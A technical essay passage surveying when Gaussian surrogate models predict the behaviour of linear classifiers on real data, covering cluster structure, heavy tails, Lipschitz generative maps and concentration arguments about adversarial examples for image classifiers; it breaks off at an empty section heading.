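A linear model reduces each input to one score, so non-Gaussian structure can affect that score only if the trained weights point along it. That depends mainly on the labels, because training turns the weights towards directions that predict them. If the data have two humps or a long tail in such a direction, the score may have them too. This explains much of the disagreement among the results so far. With coin-flip labels, a single Gaussian matched photographs closely, but it failed for logistic regression on animals versus other objects.

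### Two clusters on a line

Suppose the data form two clusters of equal size, with centres 2 units on either side of the origin and noise of variance 1 in every direction. A weight vector of length 1 along the line joining the centres gives a score of $+2$ or $-2$ plus noise of variance 1, for a total variance of 5. About 16% of the scores fall within 1 of zero, compared with 35% for a Gaussian of the same variance. Inputs with scores near zero are the hardest to classify, so the Gaussian surrogate makes the task look harder than it is.

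Whether prediction error differs between the clusters and the Gaussian depends on how error is measured. If the label is the sign of the score after adding more Gaussian noise of variance 1, the best guess is the sign of the score before that noise. This guess is wrong about 7% of the time for the clusters and 13% for the Gaussian. If the task is to predict the noisy score itself, the best prediction has a mean squared error of exactly 1 in both cases.

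The two humps fade quickly as the weights turn away from the line. If the cosine of the angle between them is $c$, the score is $\pm2c$ plus unit noise, and its excess kurtosis is

$$-\frac{2(2c)^4}{(1+(2c)^2)^2}.$$

This is $-1.28$ along the line and $-0.5$ at an angle of 60 degrees, where the humps merge into one.

A simple training rule shows how the labels determine the direction. The rule uses the average of $y_ix_i$ over $n$ samples as the weight vector. If $y_i=\pm1$ indicates the cluster, this average is a cluster centre, of length 2, plus noise of length about $\sqrt{d/n}$. With two samples per coordinate, the noise has length 0.71, and the cosine between the weight vector and the centre is 0.94. If the labels are coin flips, the centres cancel out and the cosine is only about $\sqrt{5/d}$, or 0.04 in 3,072 dimensions. The same inputs therefore give scores whose distribution has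 two humps when the labels indicate the cluster and is a bell curve when they are random.

### Labels from a random target

Random labels leave nothing to learn, so they cannot be used to test predictions of the error on new data. *Are Gaussian data all you need?* replaces them with labels from a linear target. The inputs come from a Gaussian mixture, and each label is $\theta_0\cdot x$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\Delta$, or the sign of that sum for classification. There are $\alpha=n/d$ samples per coordinate. Pesce and colleagues calculate the training and test errors with the replica method, a statistical physics technique that is not fully rigorous, and cite an existing proof that they say can be adapted to their setting.

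The cluster centres do not affect either error if the target is uncorrelated with them, both before and after weighting by the clusters' covariances. The loss and the noise must also treat positive and negative labels symmetrically, and the penalty must be quadratic. The trained weights then have no systematic component along the centres, so the score has the same mean in every cluster. If the clusters also share one covariance, the mixture gives the same errors as a single Gaussian.

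For Gaussian data with pure-noise labels, a linear classifier can perfectly separate at most two samples per coordinate. This threshold grows without limit as the label noise shrinks, and it is the same for a mixture with equal covariances.

For squared loss with almost no penalty and $\alpha>1$, the result is even simpler. The training error is

$$\frac{(\alpha-1)\,\Delta}{\alpha},$$

whatever the clusters' covariances. With two samples per coordinate, it is half the noise variance. As with random labels, this formula holds for any inputs of full rank, because the target is exactly linear and only the noise is left to fit.

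Pesce and colleagues tested these predictions on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10. They passed the images through 2,000 random features and generated new labels from randomly drawn target weights, with noise variance 0.3 or 3. With almost no penalty, the training errors of ridge and logistic regression followed the curves for Gaussian inputs with independent coordinates. With stronger penalties, a Gaussian with the covariance of the features predicted the errors well in the two cases they tried, ridge regression on CIFAR-10 and logistic regression on MNIST.

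The test errors are better evidence, and they also matched the Gaussian prediction. For unpenalized least squares, that prediction is $\alpha\Delta/(\alpha-1)$, or twice the noise variance at $\alpha=2$, and linear algebra alone does not guarantee this value for other data. When the team replaced the random features with raw CIFAR-10 pixels, the training error still followed the formula but the test error clearly did not. The same happened with wavelet scattering features and with a fixed orthogonal transform of the pixels. So even for a random target, the match on test data depended on the random features.

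### Two ways to break the match

Pesce and colleagues attribute the failure on raw images to clusters with different covariances. They demonstrate the effect with an artificial mixture of two clusters. In the larger cluster, with 80% of the points, some coordinates have variance 0.1 and the others have variance 1.9. In the smaller cluster, these variances are swapped. The training error for ridge regression matches the Gaussian prediction, but the test error does not.

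The size of the discrepancy follows from their equations. Suppose half the coordinates have each variance and there is no penalty. Unpenalized regression makes the same predictions after any invertible linear change of coordinates, so we can rescale the data until the overall covariance is the identity. The average squared length of a point is then about $0.73d$ in the large cluster and $2.10d$ in the small one. Errors in the weights affect predictions more for long inputs, and the small cluster has too few samples to correct them. At $\alpha=2$, the test error is about $2.37\Delta$ instead of $2\Delta$. Raw photographs also vary widely in length, which may be why they failed the same test.

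The other way to break the match is to let the target correlate with the cluster centres. For two clusters with opposite centres and identity covariance, Pesce and colleagues prove that the ridge errors equal the Gaussian ones multiplied by

$$1-\pi^2A,$$

where $\pi$ measures the overlap of the target with the centres and $A$ depends on the sample ratio, the penalty, the noise and the distance between the centres. In simulations with 500 dimensions, $\alpha=1.2$ and a penalty of 0.7, the training errors of both ridge and logistic regression departed from the Gaussian prediction as the target turned towards the centres.

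For ridge regression, however, this gap comes from the choice of surrogate. The comparison uses a Gaussian with the covariance *within* each cluster, which leaves out the variance added by the separation between the centres. With clusters at $\pm2$, a target along the line joining them, no label noise, and the simulation's penalty and sample ratio, the formula gives a test error 44% lower than for a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. The difference disappears if the Gaussian has variance 5 along that line, as the data do, and the algebra gives the same result for any target in this model.

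This may also explain why earlier Gaussian predictions for ridge regression worked on real labels, which surely correlate with clusters in the data. Pesce and colleagues suggest that a target fitted to real labels need not correlate much with the clusters when there are many more features than samples. A simpler explanation is that those predictions used the covariance of the whole dataset, which includes the separation between clusters.

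### Why squared loss tolerates a non-Gaussian score

Let the label be $y=\theta^*\cdot x+\varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ and is independent of $x$. For any trained weights $\hat\theta$, the mean squared error on new data is

$$(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top\,\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)+\sigma^2 .$$

Given the weights, the formula depends on the inputs only through their mean and covariance, because it contains only averages of products of two coordinates. This is true even if the distribution of the score has two humps.

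The weights depend on the random training sample, so we also need the sampling errors to have the same effect for real and Gaussian data. Yaakoubi and colleagues derive a formula for the limiting test error that depends on the inputs only through their mean and covariance. It agrees with the classical formula from random matrix theory for linear transformations of independent coordinates, and extends that formula to concentrated data. It doesn't cover the mixture with swapped variances, because after rescaling, the squared length per coordinate has two typical values, whereas for concentrated data it has only one.

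The earlier ridge example with two-humped coordinates comes from a simulation with 30 coordinates and 50 samples, in which the loss was

$$(1-\eta)(s-y)^2+\eta\,|s-y|,$$

where $s$ is the score. At $\eta=0$, which is ridge regression, the histogram of the scores was visibly not Gaussian, yet Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance gave the correct test error. For $\eta>0$ they did not. The absolute value is not smooth at zero, so this loss violates the assumptions of the theory, but the simulation does not depend on the theory to show that the surrogate fails.

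The fitted weights make the average product of $x$ and the slope of the loss equal to zero. With squared loss, the slope is proportional to $s-y$, so this condition is an equation in second moments. With absolute error, the slope depends only on whether the score is too high or too low, and how often each occurs depends on the shape of the distribution.

### Classes built from independent factors

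Mai and Liao work out when a classifier differs between real and Gaussian data, and when only its accuracy does. Their surrogate has one Gaussian per class, so they test whether the distribution *within* a class affects the result. The two clusters at $\pm2$ would pass this test if each cluster were a class.

In their model, an input is a sum of independent factors along fixed directions $v_k$:

$$x=\sum_{k=1}^{p}(y\,s_k+e_k)\,v_k,\qquad y=\pm1 .$$

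The noise terms $e_k$ have mean zero, variance 1 and symmetric distributions. A fixed number $q$ of the factors are informative, which means that the signal $s_k$ is positive. The others have $s_k=0$ and contain no information about the class. The conditions on the data are:

- The factors have bounded fourth moments.
- The informative directions are orthogonal to the uninformative ones.
- The dimension and the number of samples grow in proportion.
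- The distance between the class centres stays of order 1, and so does the variance in every direction.

The loss must be convex with a continuous slope, and the slope must not be zero when the score is zero. The loss's second and third derivatives must be bounded except at finitely many points. These conditions allow squared loss, logistic loss and the squared hinge loss, which is the square of the amount by which a score falls short of a safe margin. They exclude the ordinary hinge loss and absolute error. The penalty is quadratic.

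Under these conditions, the score of a new input has approximately the distribution of

$$y\,m+\sigma Z+\psi_1e_1+\dots+\psi_qe_q,$$

where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian number and a system of equations determines the constants $m$, $\sigma$ and $\psi_k$. The thousands of uninformative factors merge into the Gaussian term, whatever their individual distributions. The informative ones are too few for a central limit theorem, and the classifier gives them too much weight for their shapes to disappear. According to the theorem, accuracy matches that of the Gaussian mixture exactly when the noise in the informative factors is Gaussian.

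Mai and Liao checked this with 200 dimensions, 600 samples and one informative factor. When the noise was Gaussian in the informative factor and uniform in the other 199, the scores looked like those from a Gaussian mixture. When only the informative factor had uniform noise and the rest had Gaussian noise, the distribution of the scores changed shape.

In a more extreme example, the informative factor has a signal of $\sqrt2$ and coin-flip noise, $e_1=\pm1$. One class then takes only the values 0.41 and 2.41, and the other only $-0.41$ and $-2.41$. A classifier using the right direction would make no errors on this data, but would misclassify about 8% of inputs from the matching Gaussian mixture.

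Training with squared loss cannot use this structure. Mai and Liao prove that when the informative noise is not Gaussian, the classifier is the same as one trained on the matching Gaussian mixture only if the slope of the loss is linear in the score, as it is for squared loss. Logistic loss has a shallow slope for inputs far on the correct side of the boundary and a steeper one for inputs near it, so the shape of each class affects the weights.

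In one experiment, two informative factors had signals of 1.5 and 0.5, and the noise in the first took one of two equally likely values. The first factor alone separates the classes perfectly, whereas with Gaussian noise the best classifier would use both. With 800 samples, logistic regression was more accurate than squared loss, even with the best possible penalty for squared loss. It had no advantage on the matching Gaussian mixture, which agrees with earlier proofs that squared loss is optimal there. Choosing a loss by analyzing the mixture would therefore give the wrong choice for the original data.

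Similar patterns appear in Fashion-MNIST. With 512 training images, the team compared two pairs of classes:

| | Coats and sandals | Dresses and sneakers |
|---|---|---|
| Leading principal coordinates | Strongly asymmetric | Close to Gaussian |
| Accuracy compared with the Gaussian mixture | Clearly different for all three losses | Close for all three losses |
| Training on the mixture, testing on real images | Same accuracy as real training only for squared loss | About the same accuracy for all three losses |
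| Best loss | Logistic and squared hinge beat squared loss | Little difference |

The theorem does not strictly cover these images because it assumes symmetric noise, which the coats and sandals clearly lack, and comparable variance in every direction, which photographs do not have. Mai and Liao chose these two pairs, out of the 45 that ten classes form, to illustrate opposite cases, so the experiment does not show how common either case is.

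### An informative part plus Gaussian noise

Photographs do not come with a list of independent factors. Yaakoubi and colleagues drop this requirement and assume instead that each input and its label together satisfy a Poincaré inequality. For smooth convex losses and smooth, strongly convex penalties, they split the score of a new input into the two parts described earlier:

$$x\cdot\mu+\alpha_*Z .$$

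The first term, $x\cdot\mu$, where $\mu$ is the average trained weight vector, is the informative part and may have any distribution. The second is independent Gaussian noise of size $\alpha_*$ that comes from the training sample. Adding independent Gaussian noise cannot make a non-Gaussian variable exactly Gaussian, so the score is Gaussian only if $x\cdot\mu$ is.

Yaakoubi and colleagues derive Mai and Liao's equations from their own more general ones, as the special case in which $x\cdot\mu$ contains a few independent factors.

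The direction of $\mu$ is not always the obvious one. Suppose each input is $ym$ plus Gaussian noise with covariance $C$, where $\pm m$ are the class centres. With ridge penalty $\lambda$, the average weight vector is proportional to

$$(\lambda I+\nu C)^{-1}m$$

for some positive number $\nu$. If the centres differ equally in two coordinates whose noise variances are 1 and 9, and the penalty is weak, the first coordinate gets nine times the weight of the second. To see what shape the score will have, one should therefore look along this adjusted direction, not along the line between the class averages.

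Yaakoubi and colleagues tested the decomposition on raw MNIST pixels by training a linear classifier to separate 3s and 6s from 4s and 7s. The histograms of the scores were clearly not Gaussian, but the informative part plus Gaussian noise reproduced them closely. The corrected theory also followed the classifier's real performance. Predictions that assumed a Gaussian score were far off, as was the performance on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance as the images.

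Merging the digits probably makes the test harder for a Gaussian, because each class then contains two different shapes. Many practical categories are also mixtures. For example, separating animals from other objects in CIFAR-10 puts frogs and horses in one class.

### What rests on a conjecture

The formulas for $\mu$ and $\alpha_*$ come from the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, which grew out of a comparison result by Yehoram Gordon. Training a linear model can be written as a problem with a minimum over the weights and a maximum over auxiliary variables, linked by the matrix of training data. If the matrix is Gaussian, the theorem replaces this problem with a much simpler one that has two random vectors in place of the matrix, and the two problems have nearly the same solution in high dimension.

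Yaakoubi and colleagues conjecture that the replacement also works for concentrated data that are not Gaussian. Several of their results depend on this conjecture:

- the equations that determine $\mu$ and $\alpha_*$;
- the replacement of a general smooth penalty with a quadratic one;
- their formula for the test error of ridge regression;
- their theorem on the distribution of the score, which also assumes that the trained weights are Gaussian.

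Their proof that the trained weights concentrate does not depend on the conjecture. The simulations in which Gaussian data give the wrong error do not depend on it either, because they compare measured results directly.

The conjecture also has some independent support. Its equations match those from a direct random-matrix calculation for ridge regression and those Mai and Liao derived by removing one training sample at a time.

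### Measuring the score

For a given dataset, set of labels and loss, the most direct way to test whether the labels depend on non-Gaussian directions is to train the model and compare the histogram of its scores with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. The scores should come from images the model has not seen, because training distorts the scores of the images it uses. Testing a mixture with one Gaussian per class requires a separate comparison for each class.

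Training two models on separate halves of the training set makes it possible to estimate how much of the score is noise. Their scores on the same new image share the informative part but fluctuate independently, so the average squared difference is about $2\alpha_*^2$. Averaging the weights of many such models removes most of the noise and reveals the shape of the informative part. If that part is far from Gaussian but small compared with $\alpha_*$, a Gaussian prediction may still be accurate enough.

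Even when the histogram is bell-shaped, the surrogate can predict the wrong mean or variance, so both need checking against the measured values. For squared error, the histogram's shape matters less than whether the inputs have similar lengths after rescaling to identity covariance, as the mixture with swapped variances shows. New labels require a new measurement, even on the same images, because they can change the direction of the weights.

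For the misclassification rate, the part of the histogram near the decision threshold matters most. With the two clusters at $\pm2$, about 1,600 of 10,000 new inputs would score within 1 of zero, while the Gaussian predicts about 3,500. The sampling error in such a count is only about 40.

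## Whether a smooth map can produce separate classes and heavy tails

The argument from image generators depends on the size of the generator's Lipschitz constant $L$. The concentration bound for a 1-Lipschitz function of the images, $2e^{-t^2/2L^2}$, is informative only when the deviation $t$ exceeds about $1.2L$, because for smaller deviations it is greater than 1. Gaussian noise forms one connected cloud with few extreme values, while a real dataset may have separate classes and many extreme values. A map from the noise to such a dataset has to be steep somewhere, and we can calculate how steep.

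### The slope between two clusters

Take an equal mixture of two Gaussians on a line, with variance 1 and centres at $m$ and $-m$. The increasing map $T$ from a standard Gaussian number $z$ to this mixture preserves rank: the fraction of the noise below $z$ equals the fraction of the data below $T(z)$. Differentiating this equality gives

$$T'(z)=\frac{\varphi(z)}{g(T(z))},$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard Gaussian density and $g$ is the density of the mixture. The map stretches the noise wherever the data are sparser than the noise. By symmetry, $T(0)=0$. Each cluster contributes $\tfrac12\varphi(m)$ to the density at the midpoint, so

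$$T'(0)=\frac{\varphi(0)}{\varphi(m)}=e^{m^2/2}.$$

The slope is about 7.4 for $m=2$ and about 3,000 for $m=4$. When $m=4$, only 0.13% of the data lie between $-1$ and $1$, so the map has to spread the noise between $-0.0017$ and $0.0017$ over that interval.

With $L\approx3{,}000$, the concentration bound gives no information about deviations below about 3,500, although the data almost never leave the interval from $-8$ to $8$. A direct argument gives a much tighter bound. Within each cluster, a 1-Lipschitz function concentrates as it does for a Gaussian, and its means in the two clusters differ by at most $2m$. Together, these facts replace 3,000 in the bound with $\sqrt{1+m^2}\approx4.1$. Much of the looseness in the first bound therefore comes from deriving it through a single map.

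The Poincaré inequality weakens more. One test function rises from $-1$ to $1$ across the middle interval and is flat elsewhere. For $m=4$, its variance is nearly 1 and its average squared slope is 0.00135, so the Poincaré constant is at least 740. The recent theorems on non-Gaussian scores assume this inequality.

### A lower bound for every map

One might hope that a cleverer map, or one that starts from more noise coordinates, could avoid the steep point. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, prove that none can. Let $A$ be a set of outputs and look at the noise vectors that land in it. Moving such a vector by $r/L$ moves its output by at most $r$, so the output stays within distance $r$ of $A$. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality then implies

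$$\mathbb{P}(x\in A_r)\ \ge\ F\!\left(\frac rL+F^{-1}\big(\mathbb{P}(x\in A)\big)\right),$$

where $F$ is again the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. If a boundary splits the dataset into two large parts and few data points lie near it, $L$ must be large. If the parts are disconnected, no finite $L$ is enough.

For two spherical Gaussian clusters with standard deviation $\sigma$, centres a distance $D$ apart, and a fraction $\lambda$ of the data in one of them, the bound becomes

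$$L\ \ge\ \sigma\exp\!\left(\frac{D^2}{8\sigma^2}-\frac{F^{-1}(\lambda)^2}{2}\right).$$

The bound is again $e^{m^2/2}$ for equal clusters with $\sigma=1$ and $D=2m$. If one cluster holds only a tenth of the data, the bound falls to about 0.44 times that value, which hardly matters next to the exponential factor.

The distance between classes may grow with the dimension, even though the dimension does not appear in the formula. The Gram-matrix theorem of Seddik and colleagues allows class means with length of order $\sqrt p$. For $p=2{,}048$ features, two centres could be 45 within-class standard deviations apart, and a single map would then need a constant of at least $e^{256}$, or about $10^{111}$.

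### What trained generators do

The inequality also sets a minimum on the fraction of samples a generator puts in the gap between clusters. Suppose the clusters are at $\pm10$ and the generator puts equally many samples on each side of 0. At least 38% of its samples fall between $-5$ and $5$ if $L=10$, and at least 4% do if $L=100$. Only about 3 in 10 million points in the data fall in that range.

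Salmona and colleagues trained three kinds of generator on 50,000 samples from such mixtures. One, a variational autoencoder (VAE), learns to compress each data point into a few numbers and rebuild it, then generates data by decoding Gaussian noise. With clusters at $\pm10$, the VAE produced both clusters but put many samples between them. The GAN reached a much larger Lipschitz constant and put fewer samples in the gap, but failed to reproduce parts of the clusters. Both put about as few samples in the gap as their Lipschitz constants allowed. As $m$ grew, those constants were soon far below $e^{m^2/2}$, so neither generator could match the data.

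Forcing the slope down with spectral normalization, which kept $L$ at 1 or less, made the results worse, and the GAN produced a single cluster. When the team steered $L$ towards 5, 15 and 25, the GAN began to produce both clusters but became less stable. The techniques that make a Lipschitz constant small enough for the theory therefore make it harder to fit separate classes.

The third generator, a diffusion model, separated the clusters well. The team got similar results in 784 dimensions, on 20,002 images made by adding noise to one handwritten 3 and one handwritten 7. The VAE and the GAN failed. The diffusion model kept the digits apart but got their proportions wrong.

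All three models did better on the real 3s and 7s from MNIST. The real digits were not strongly separated along the line Salmona and colleagues examined, so they were probably easier to generate. Salmona and colleagues leave open whether natural images form separate clusters. They suggest that the success of GANs on the CelebA portraits may be a sign that those images do not. That seems plausible for portraits, which differ from one another gradually, but we can infer little from them about images of ships and frogs.

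### Why the tails stay thin

Separation makes $L$ large, but power-law tails make it infinite. If the chance of a value above $t$ falls only as $t^{-a}$, it eventually exceeds the concentration bound, however large $L$ is. Matching the tail of the noise to the tail of the data shows what the map would have to do:

$$e^{-z^2/2}\approx T^{-a},\qquad\text{so}\qquad T(z)\approx e^{z^2/2a},\qquad T'(z)\approx\frac za\,e^{z^2/2a}.$$

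The slope grows without limit, though slowly at first. For $a=3$ it is about 19 at $z=4$ and about 800 at $z=6$. A noise value above 4 occurs about once in 30,000 draws, so a map with $L$ near 20 could reproduce most of the tail visible in a sample of that size. The tails of a finite dataset can show that $L$ has to be large, but they cannot refute the Lipschitz assumption on their own.

In *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows*, Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues (2019) prove a broader version. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the average of $e^{sX}$ is infinite for every $s>0$, and show that no Lipschitz map can turn light-tailed noise into heavy-tailed data. They were studying normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that turn noise into data. In one experiment, they trained a flow to turn noise with a tail coefficient of 0.15 into data with a coefficient of 0.81, but the output's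 coefficient was still 0.15.

Tam and Dunson (2025), in *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models*, show that the restriction applies to every finite feed-forward network with Lipschitz activations, and to diffusion models built from such networks, so more data or a bigger network does not remove it. They trained a GAN on 10,000 points from a two-dimensional Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite. The generated points matched the centre of the data but included no outliers. A GAN trained on 4,096 daily returns of two American stock indices reproduced the correlation between the indices but not the most extreme days.

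The limit is even stricter for bounded noise, because a Lipschitz map can only turn it into bounded data. In *Pareto GAN* (2021), a GAN with uniform noise was trained on a mixture of two Cauchy distributions, and all its samples fell between $-15$ and $15$. *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* (2024) describes two remedies, starting from heavier-tailed noise or using a map that is not Lipschitz. Either remedy drops an assumption used to prove Gaussian-type concentration.

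### What heavy tails do to Gaussian predictions

Heavy tails would not matter here if linear learners ignored them. Adomaityte, Sicuro and Vivo (2023), in *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions*, tested this with two clusters of the form

$$x=y\mu+\sqrt\Delta\,z,\qquad y=\pm1,$$

where $z$ is standard Gaussian noise and each data point has its own random variance $\Delta$. They chose a distribution for $\Delta$ that gives each cluster power-law tails and identity covariance. Both squared loss and logistic loss gave a *lower* test error than on Gaussian clusters with the same centres and covariance. The reason is that a few distant points account for much of the variance, so the typical point is closer to its centre. When the density falls off as $\|x\|^{-5}$ along each ray from the centre, counting the growing volume of the shells, the average distance from the centre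 is 11% smaller than for a Gaussian.

The Gaussian model also predicts the wrong ridge penalty. For two equal Gaussian clusters, the best penalty is infinite, since classification depends only on the direction of the weights. For the heavy-tailed clusters, the best penalty was finite. Mixing in a component with infinite variance raised the test error above the Gaussian one instead.

These data points differ in length because $\Delta$ varies, which also made the Gaussian prediction fail for the mixture with swapped variances. A $\Delta$ that takes only two values would have a similar effect, so the prediction can fail without a power law.

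For regression, Adomaityte, Defilippis and colleagues (2023), in *High-dimensional robust regression under heavy-tailed data*, study the same kind of features with labels that are linear in the input plus noise. When the features have finite variance and there are many samples per coordinate, the leading term of the ridge estimation error depends only on the variances of the noise and the features, so a Gaussian model gets this term right. If the features have infinite variance, the error falls faster with sample size than a Gaussian model predicts, because the noise is small relative to the signal in the rare samples with very large inputs, which makes the weights easier to estimate.

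The same paper also tests real inputs, the daily returns of 858 stocks over 2,519 days, with artificial linear labels. A Gaussian model predicted the ridge error poorly, and a model with the measured power-law tail did much better. However, both models gave every direction the same variance, although stocks tend to rise and fall together. The experiment therefore shows that adding heavy tails improves a crude model, but not how well a Gaussian with the full covariance of the returns would have done.

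Extreme values can also appear in single coordinates instead of scaling a whole data point. Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Risk Minimization on Entry-wise i.i.d. Heavy-Tailed Data*, analyze regression on independent coordinates with infinite variance. Even in high dimension, a few huge entries noticeably affect each weight, so some weights are estimated much more accurately than others. Using the replica method, they find a different kind of universality, in which the error for symmetric features depends on the distribution only through its tail's exponent $\alpha$ and constant factor.

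The typical prediction error then falls as $\kappa^{-1/\alpha}$, where $\kappa$ is the number of samples per coordinate. For Cauchy features $\alpha=1$, so four times as much data cuts the typical error to a quarter, compared with a half for Gaussian features. But the probability that the error exceeds any fixed large value falls only as $1/\kappa$, while for Gaussian features it falls exponentially.

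### When a small constant is enough

For one large family of distributions, $L$ is small in every dimension. Luis Caffarelli proved that a distribution is a 1-Lipschitz image of a standard Gaussian if it is more log-concave than the Gaussian, meaning that its density is the Gaussian density times $e^{-V}$ for some convex function $V$ (Neeman, 2022, *Lipschitz changes of variables via heat flow*). An example is the density proportional to $e^{-x^2/2-x^4}$. More generally, if the second derivative of minus the log density is at least $\alpha$ in every direction, then $L=1/\sqrt\alpha$ is enough. For a Gaussian with variance $1/\alpha$, this is the standard deviation.

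Caffarelli's map is the Brenier map, which moves the noise to the data with the least average squared distance. In one dimension, it is the increasing map. *A proof of the Caffarelli contraction theorem via entropic regularization* (2019) notes that the map is useful for the theory because it carries the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality over to the new distribution. But the theorem assumes a log-concave density, which has a single peak, so it does not cover data with separate clusters.

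Kim and Milman (2010), in *A Generalization of Caffarelli's Contraction Theorem via (reverse) Heat Flow*, gave another construction, in which the data diffuse until they become Gaussian and the map follows the flow backwards. A deterministic diffusion sampler does much the same, with a trained network in place of the exact flow. Neeman used this approach to allow bounded changes to the log density. *Heat flow, log-concavity, and Lipschitz transport maps* (2024) used it for Lipschitz changes, which need not be bounded.

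*Caffarelli Estimates under Lipschitz Perturbations* (Gwóźdź, 2026) proves a bound for the Brenier map that covers Gaussian mixtures. If every cluster has identity covariance and every centre lies within $\rho$ of the overall mean, the bound on $L$ depends on $\rho$ but not on the dimension. For large $\rho$, it grows roughly as $e^{4\rho^2}$. With two clusters at $\pm2$, the bound is about 84 million, while the true value of $L$ is 7.4. So a finite number of clusters at fixed distances is compatible with the Lipschitz assumption, but the bound is too large to be useful in practice.

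Gwóźdź also shows that the map shifts each noise vector by a weighted average of the centres. With clusters at $\pm4$, no vector moves by more than 4, even though the slope reaches 3,000. The map is steep only in a thin slab between the clusters, where few noise vectors land.

### One map per class

The simplest reply is to give each class its own map, as a conditional generator in effect does. The separation between classes then does not affect any of the constants. Theorems that already concern mixtures, such as those of Seddik and colleagues and Dandi and colleagues, would need little change. Theorems that assume one Poincaré inequality for the whole dataset would need a version that treats each class separately.

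The reply also assumes that the gaps in the data fall between the labelled classes. If a class such as "animals" contains separate groups, the original problem recurs within that class. The class can be split further, but each split adds a Gaussian to the matching mixture, which weakens the claim that the data behave like a mixture. Heavy tails remain a problem because a finite mixture of Lipschitz images still has thin tails.

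### Steep maps made of gentle steps

A diffusion model can build a steep map from many gentle steps, because the stretching factors of the steps multiply. This would explain why Salmona and colleagues' diffusion model separated its clusters even though the network it applied at each step had a fairly small Lipschitz constant.

Making the map steeper weakens the concentration bound. Tam and Dunson's bound for diffusion models contains the product of the Lipschitz constants of all the steps, so it is too loose to constrain much when the sampler is steep enough to separate classes. Ghane and colleagues avoid the product by assuming that each step is a contraction. If that held everywhere, and the sampler added no further noise, the whole map would have $L\le80$, the standard deviation of the starting noise. By the lower bound above, two equal clusters with standard deviations between 0.1 and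 1 could then be at most about six or seven of those standard deviations apart. Because Ghane and colleagues generate each class separately, this would limit how distinct the groups within a class can be.

The rare exceptions that their theorem allows can make its conclusion false. For example, a map could add 10 to the first noise coordinate when it is positive and subtract 10 when it is negative, with the jump smoothed over an interval of width $e^{-d}$. The slope is exactly 1 outside that interval, and the coordinate falls inside it with probability below $e^{-d}$. Yet the first output coordinate forms two clusters 20 apart and does not concentrate. Bounding the slope at typical inputs is therefore not enough to guarantee concentration. The assumption must bound how much the map stretches the distances between typical inputs, including those on opposite sides of a gap.

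### Measuring the constant

The slope of a trained generator at a noise vector is the largest singular value of its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs. The steepest slope found is a lower bound on $L$. Random noise vectors rarely have steep slopes. With clusters at $\pm4$, the slope exceeds 100 for only about 0.3% of draws. A better search would follow the arc between two noise vectors that produce clearly different images and record the steepest slope along it.

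For a generator that receives no labels, a moderate slope along such arcs could mean either that the real classes blend into one another or that the generator fills gaps in the real data, as the VAE did. Comparing how many in-between images appear among generated and real photographs would distinguish these cases. If the slope jumps between classes but stays moderate within them, one map per class is the right model. Jumps within a class would count against that model too.

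Even if the slope $L$ is moderate, the concentration bound rules out very little unless $L$ is also small compared with the distances between images of the same class. One would also have to repeat the measurement on generators of increasing resolution to check that $L$ does not grow relative to those distances. Even then, a small $L$ would describe only the generator. Testing whether real data have heavier tails requires comparing the most extreme real examples with the most extreme generated ones.

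## Whether real images concentrate as the model predicts

An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often too small for a person to notice, that flips a classifier's answer. If images are smooth functions of Gaussian noise, the isoperimetric inequality implies that every imperfect classifier has errors within a certain distance of most images. Several theorists proposed that this explains why image classifiers are easy to fool. Researchers can use this proposal to test the Gaussian model by measuring how fragile real networks are and how concentrated real images are.

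### From rare errors to nearby errors

Suppose a generator with Lipschitz constant $L$ turns noise vectors $z$ into images, and a classifier gets 1% of the images wrong. Let $A$ be the set of noise vectors behind those errors. Since $0.01=F(-2.33)$, where $F$ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function, the isoperimetric inequality gives

$$\mathbb{P}(z\in A_r)\ \ge\ F(r-2.33).$$

Half of all noise vectors therefore lie within 2.33 of an error, and 99% lie within 4.65. A typical noise vector with 128 coordinates has length 11.3, so these distances are 21% and 41% of its length. The corresponding distances between images are at most $2.33L$ and $4.65L$.

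Changes of that relative size would be easy to see. But the distances 2.33 and 4.65 don't depend on the dimension, while the length of the noise vector grows with it. With 10,000 coordinates, the distances are 2.3% and 4.7% of that length. The argument predicts tiny perturbations only if the noise has many coordinates and $L$ is small compared with the length of an image.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) applies the inequality to changes in the classifier's answer instead of to its errors. If a classifier gives two answers equally often, at least 68% of noise vectors lie within distance 1 of one that gets the other answer, and 95% within distance 2. This holds even for a perfect classifier or a person, because moving the noise vector may turn an image of a cat into an image of a dog. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if small perturbations cannot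 fool human vision, natural images are not smooth functions of very high-dimensional Gaussian noise. They see no contradiction for generators with about 100 noise coordinates, where the predicted perturbations are large.

They compared the prediction with real networks on images from a GAN with 100 noise coordinates, trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows the perturbation size that is enough to change the answer for a quarter of the images, as a percentage of the typical length of a noise vector or image.

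| Perturbation | Theoretical limit | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the noise vector | 1.6% | 0.30% | 0.36% |
| From one generated image to another | 10% | 0.59% | 0.83% |
| Of the image, in any direction | 10% | 0.02% | 0.20% |

Adversarial training means training on images that an attacker has already perturbed. The limit for noise vectors follows from the inequality. If ten answers are equally common, at least a quarter of the vectors lie within 0.16 of a vector with a different answer, while a typical vector has length 10.

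The last row shows results for the usual kind of attack, against which even the adversarially trained network is 50 times more fragile than the limit requires. An attacker can fool the ordinary network with a perturbation about 30 times smaller if the perturbed image doesn't have to be a generated image. Concentration of the images does not explain that difference. Fawzi and colleagues prove that it is avoidable in principle, because a classifier that first replaces its input with the nearest generated image can withstand unrestricted perturbations at least half as large as those it withstands when the perturbed image must be a generated one.

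### One generator per class

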